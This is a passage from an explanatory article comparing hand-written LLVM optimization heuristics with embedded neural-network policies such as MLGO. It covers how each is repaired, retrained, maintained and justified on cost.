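With either kind of policy, the user can fix this program immediately by marking the function as never to be inlined. But the next person with a similar function will hit the same problem, so an engineer decides to repair the policy.

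If the policy is written in C++, the engineer can find the condition that accepted the call. In the four-line example from the first section, this would be the last condition, which accepts functions of up to two basic blocks with a cost estimate below 20. If the logging function's estimate is 18, lowering the limit from 20 to 18 excludes it. The change also excludes every other function of this kind that scores 18 or 19, and some of those may have been good choices, so the engineer runs the size benchmarks. If other programs grow, a narrower condition might work, such as one that applies only to functions with more than 100 callers.

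If the policy is a network, the engineer can log the eleven inputs and the decision, but nobody can read a reason from the weights. It helps to look first for calls with the same inputs that the compiler was right to inline. If there are any, training can't separate them from the bad call, and somebody has to add a new input to the compiler before retraining. If there aren't, the engineer can add the program to the training corpus and retrain.

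Fuchsia's instructions for training a model, for example, require the engineer to produce a corpus first. The engineer builds the operating system with the learned inliner off and with LLVM IR saved inside the compiled files, then keeps the size report for comparison.

| | C++ heuristic | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | Trace the call to the condition that accepted it | Log the inputs and answer, and look for similar calls |
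| Make the change | Edit a limit or add a condition | Add the program to the corpus, add an input if necessary, and retrain |
| Check it | Run the tests and size benchmarks | Run them on each promising new model |
| Release it | Merge the patch | Publish the model and rebuild every compiler that contains it |
| People | A contributor and a reviewer | Someone who can train the model, someone who knows the compiler, and the owner of the corpus |
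| Resources | A machine that can build LLVM and the benchmarks | The same, plus the corpus, the training software and anything from a workstation to several hundred processor threads |

Retraining may not even fix the reported call. If the engineer adds one file to a corpus of 25,000 and the trainer picks files at random, it will pick that file only about 0.004% of the time. The engineer could make the trainer pick it more often, but that might make the network worse on the other files. Training is also less routine than it looks in the table. According to *[LLVM-DEV'24] LLVM ♥ ML Workshop* (2024), a set of discussion notes from LLVM's developer meeting, Google had to train many register-allocation models to find one that had any effect.

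Link-time optimization adds more choices, because the compiler can inline both before and after it combines information from different source files. In *[Queries] Regarding usage of LLVM built with Pretrained Models and Development Mode*, a discussion on the training project's page, an MLGO developer recommends starting with the later stage and says that after that "you need to experiment". For 32-bit Chrome on Android, Google trained the model mostly on the later stage and then adjusted it for the earlier one. For 64-bit, it used the model only in the later stage.

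People who already have a training system see this differently. Asked how a model should handle a new situation, the engineers at the 2024 workshop replied, "General answer is just to retrain." They had found retraining necessary only when the mix of input values changed, not every time somebody edited the code. Trofin hopes that regular automatic retraining can replace the usual cycle of running benchmarks and seeing what breaks. An owner who cares about the total size of a thousand programs may also be content to leave one bad choice unfixed, though the user who reported it probably won't be.

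The best-supported explanation is that reviewed code is easier to repair, because MLGO's own developers also raise the issue of repair. On a slide from the 2022 panel, Doerfert and colleagues call maintainability "make or break" and ask for an acceptable and predictable operating cost. The same slide lists open questions, including when a model needs retraining and how to fix a regression.

### Who looks after the result

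People outside the original team can take over reviewed code. Nikolas Klauser simplified the code around AlphaDev's routines without DeepMind's help, and the rewrite rules LLVM has already adopted from Souper still work even though Google has reportedly archived the project. An embedded model and the code around it depend much more on the team that trained the model.

For example, MLGO's first training method needed a second model to estimate the size of each function. In late 2020, after the team had switched methods, Trofin wrote in the review of the inlining network that they should probably remove the size model but hadn't got around to it. Five years later, Grossman (2025), in *[MLGO] Delete InlineSizeEstimatorAnalysis*, proposed deleting the code that used the model. He described the code as unused for a couple of years and "a bit of a maintenance burden", but he left the model in place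 because a test still relied on it. Ordinary code can also sit unused for years, but here the MLGO developers themselves finally dealt with it.

Newer parts have also needed attention. In June 2025 Trofin approved *Reland "[MLGO][IR2Vec] Integrating IR2Vec with MLInliner"* (2025). Relanding a change means merging it again after a revert, so the first attempt to connect IR2Vec to the inliner had evidently gone wrong. The sorting code was also reverted and merged again, so this is weak evidence of a problem specific to networks.

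Reviewed code may also meet less resistance because it affects fewer programs. AlphaDev's routines run only when a program sorts simple numbers, and a rewrite rule acts only where its pattern occurs. An inlining policy affects almost every program, and the notes from the 2024 workshop describe the effects of its choices as "cascading".

Reviewers are probably more careful with changes that affect more programs, but that number depends on whether the change is to inlining or sorting, not on whether it is a neural network or code. An inlining heuristic written in C++ affects as many programs as a network that does the same job. Magellan's evolved heuristic is readable, yet there is still no public evidence that LLVM's developers have merged it.

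### The two routes have mostly had different jobs

AlphaDev's developers could test a sorting routine on every possible order of its inputs, and a solver can check a rewrite rule. Searches for fixed routines or rules have mostly targeted problems like these, where the answer can be confirmed independently of the search. MLGO's networks make choices that have no right answer to check. Engineers have to judge register allocation by noisy measurements of speed. They can measure file size exactly, but a policy that shrinks one program may enlarge another, so the result depends on which programs they measure.

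Developers have been slow to agree on those measurements. In the talk *Common Facilities for ML-Guided Optimizations in LLVM*, Trofin (2023) listed as ongoing work a way to score how much better or worse a new policy is than the old one. In November 2025, according to *[RFC] MLGO*, the developers were still planning an easily accessible benchmark for comparing models fairly. A reviewer can open a link to a proof of a rewrite rule but has had no comparable public test to run on a new model.

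Sorting the cases by both form and task shows how uneven the evidence is:

| | Someone can check the result against a specification | Only measurements can show whether it is good |
|---|---|---|
| Code | AlphaDev's sorting routines and the rewrite rules: merged and on by default | Magellan's inlining heuristic: no public evidence of a merge. Borg's scoring formula: in production at Google |
| Network | Neural Instruction Combiner: a research project | MLGO: merged as an option and in production at Google |

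The Neural Instruction Combiner, which Dibyendu Das of Intel presented at the 2022 panel, is a rare attempt to use a neural network for peephole optimization. The network takes a block of instructions and generates a more efficient version, and tools including Alive2 check that the new block is a valid replacement. A compiler vendor that shipped the network would have to run such checks during compilation or trust its output unchecked. A developer who turns the same discovery into a rule needs to prove the rule correct only once, which is a good reason to choose code for this kind of task.

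Most comparisons are between AlphaDev's sorting routines, which entered as reviewed code, and MLGO, which embeds a model in the compiler. The two differ in form, task, the people and outside software involved, and the number of programs affected. If AlphaDev's routines met less resistance than MLGO, any of these differences could be the reason.

The right-hand column is a fairer comparison, and it shows no clear advantage for code. Google has put both a formula and a network into production, while LLVM enables neither an evolved heuristic nor a network by default. Oracle reportedly ships GraalVM with a network on by default. Three or four cases are too few to show that the choice between code and a model makes no difference, but they don't support a large effect either.

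A better argument that an optimization's form affects its acceptance is that LLVM's developers have spent years merging hand-written changes to the inlining heuristic. These changes have no specification to meet and affect every program, so merging them shows that the developers will accept code based on measurements. But the changes usually came in small steps from people who could explain them, and nobody has tested whether a complete replacement from an automated search would be accepted in the same way.

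### When a network is worth the trouble

Trofin's 2020 proposal puts the case for each side. He thought that the main advantages of hand-written heuristics were that they needed no extra software and were easier for people to analyse and improve. Their weakness was complexity. Whenever engineers add a property for the heuristic to consider, they have to think about how it interacts with the others. Even if they consider only pairs, n properties give

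$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

interactions, which is 55 for MLGO's original eleven inputs and 703 for the 38 that Magellan's developers used. Engineers respond by leaving properties out. They also keep the set of benchmarks small enough to study by hand, so the heuristic may suit those programs better than others.

Training can handle many more combinations and programs. Doerfert and colleagues argued that engineers already fix the most heavily used parts of a program well, while machine learning finds savings in the "lukewarm" parts. That fits large data-centre services, where a request passes through a lot of code and no single function dominates. For inlining, though, Magellan's short C++ policy did about as well as a neural network, so the interactions may matter less than Trofin expected, at least when optimizing for size.

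A network also suits an owner who cares about a particular set of programs. Google trained its register-allocation models for data-centre software on one family of Intel processors, Skylake. The engineers at the 2024 workshop doubted that such models would work well on other kinds of processor, but they thought it reasonable for a data-centre owner to train one for each kind. Google wasn't trying to make a ready-made model that would work on other people's programs. This specialization suits Google, but it is a drawback for a public compiler, whose developers don't know what people will compile with it.

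Some owners value size savings far more than others. Trofin mentions cloud machines whose boot partition, the storage that holds their start-up software, has a fixed size. If the software no longer fits, shrinking it by a few percent can make an update possible. The 2022 panel reported size savings of 20% at best on Google's projects, compared with 3–7% in the original tests.

For speed, the sums depend on scale. If a network saves a fraction g of the C that an owner spends on computing each year, it pays for a team costing T when

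$$g\times C>T$$

If the team costs $2 million a year and the network cuts computing costs by 0.5%, the savings exceed the team's cost only when the owner spends more than $400 million a year on computing. A company that spends $1 million would save $5,000, which wouldn't pay for the time needed to set up the training. Trofin says that gains of 0.5–1% matter a lot at Google, and in the October 2025 talk on *Magellan*, the project's team said that compiler optimization has a large financial effect across its fleet of machines. For most other LLVM users, a heuristic that somebody else maintains makes more financial sense, even if it performs slightly worse.

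A shared model could change that. The engineers at the 2024 workshop suggested training one on programs contributed by LLVM's users and shipping it with each release, so that only people who wanted more than it offered would have to train their own. Keeping the weights in a separate file, as mtrofin proposed, would help because LLVM could then include a "sufficiently good" network design that people could train using evolution strategies, without an outside ML framework. Someone would still have to choose the programs, retrain the model and answer bug reports.
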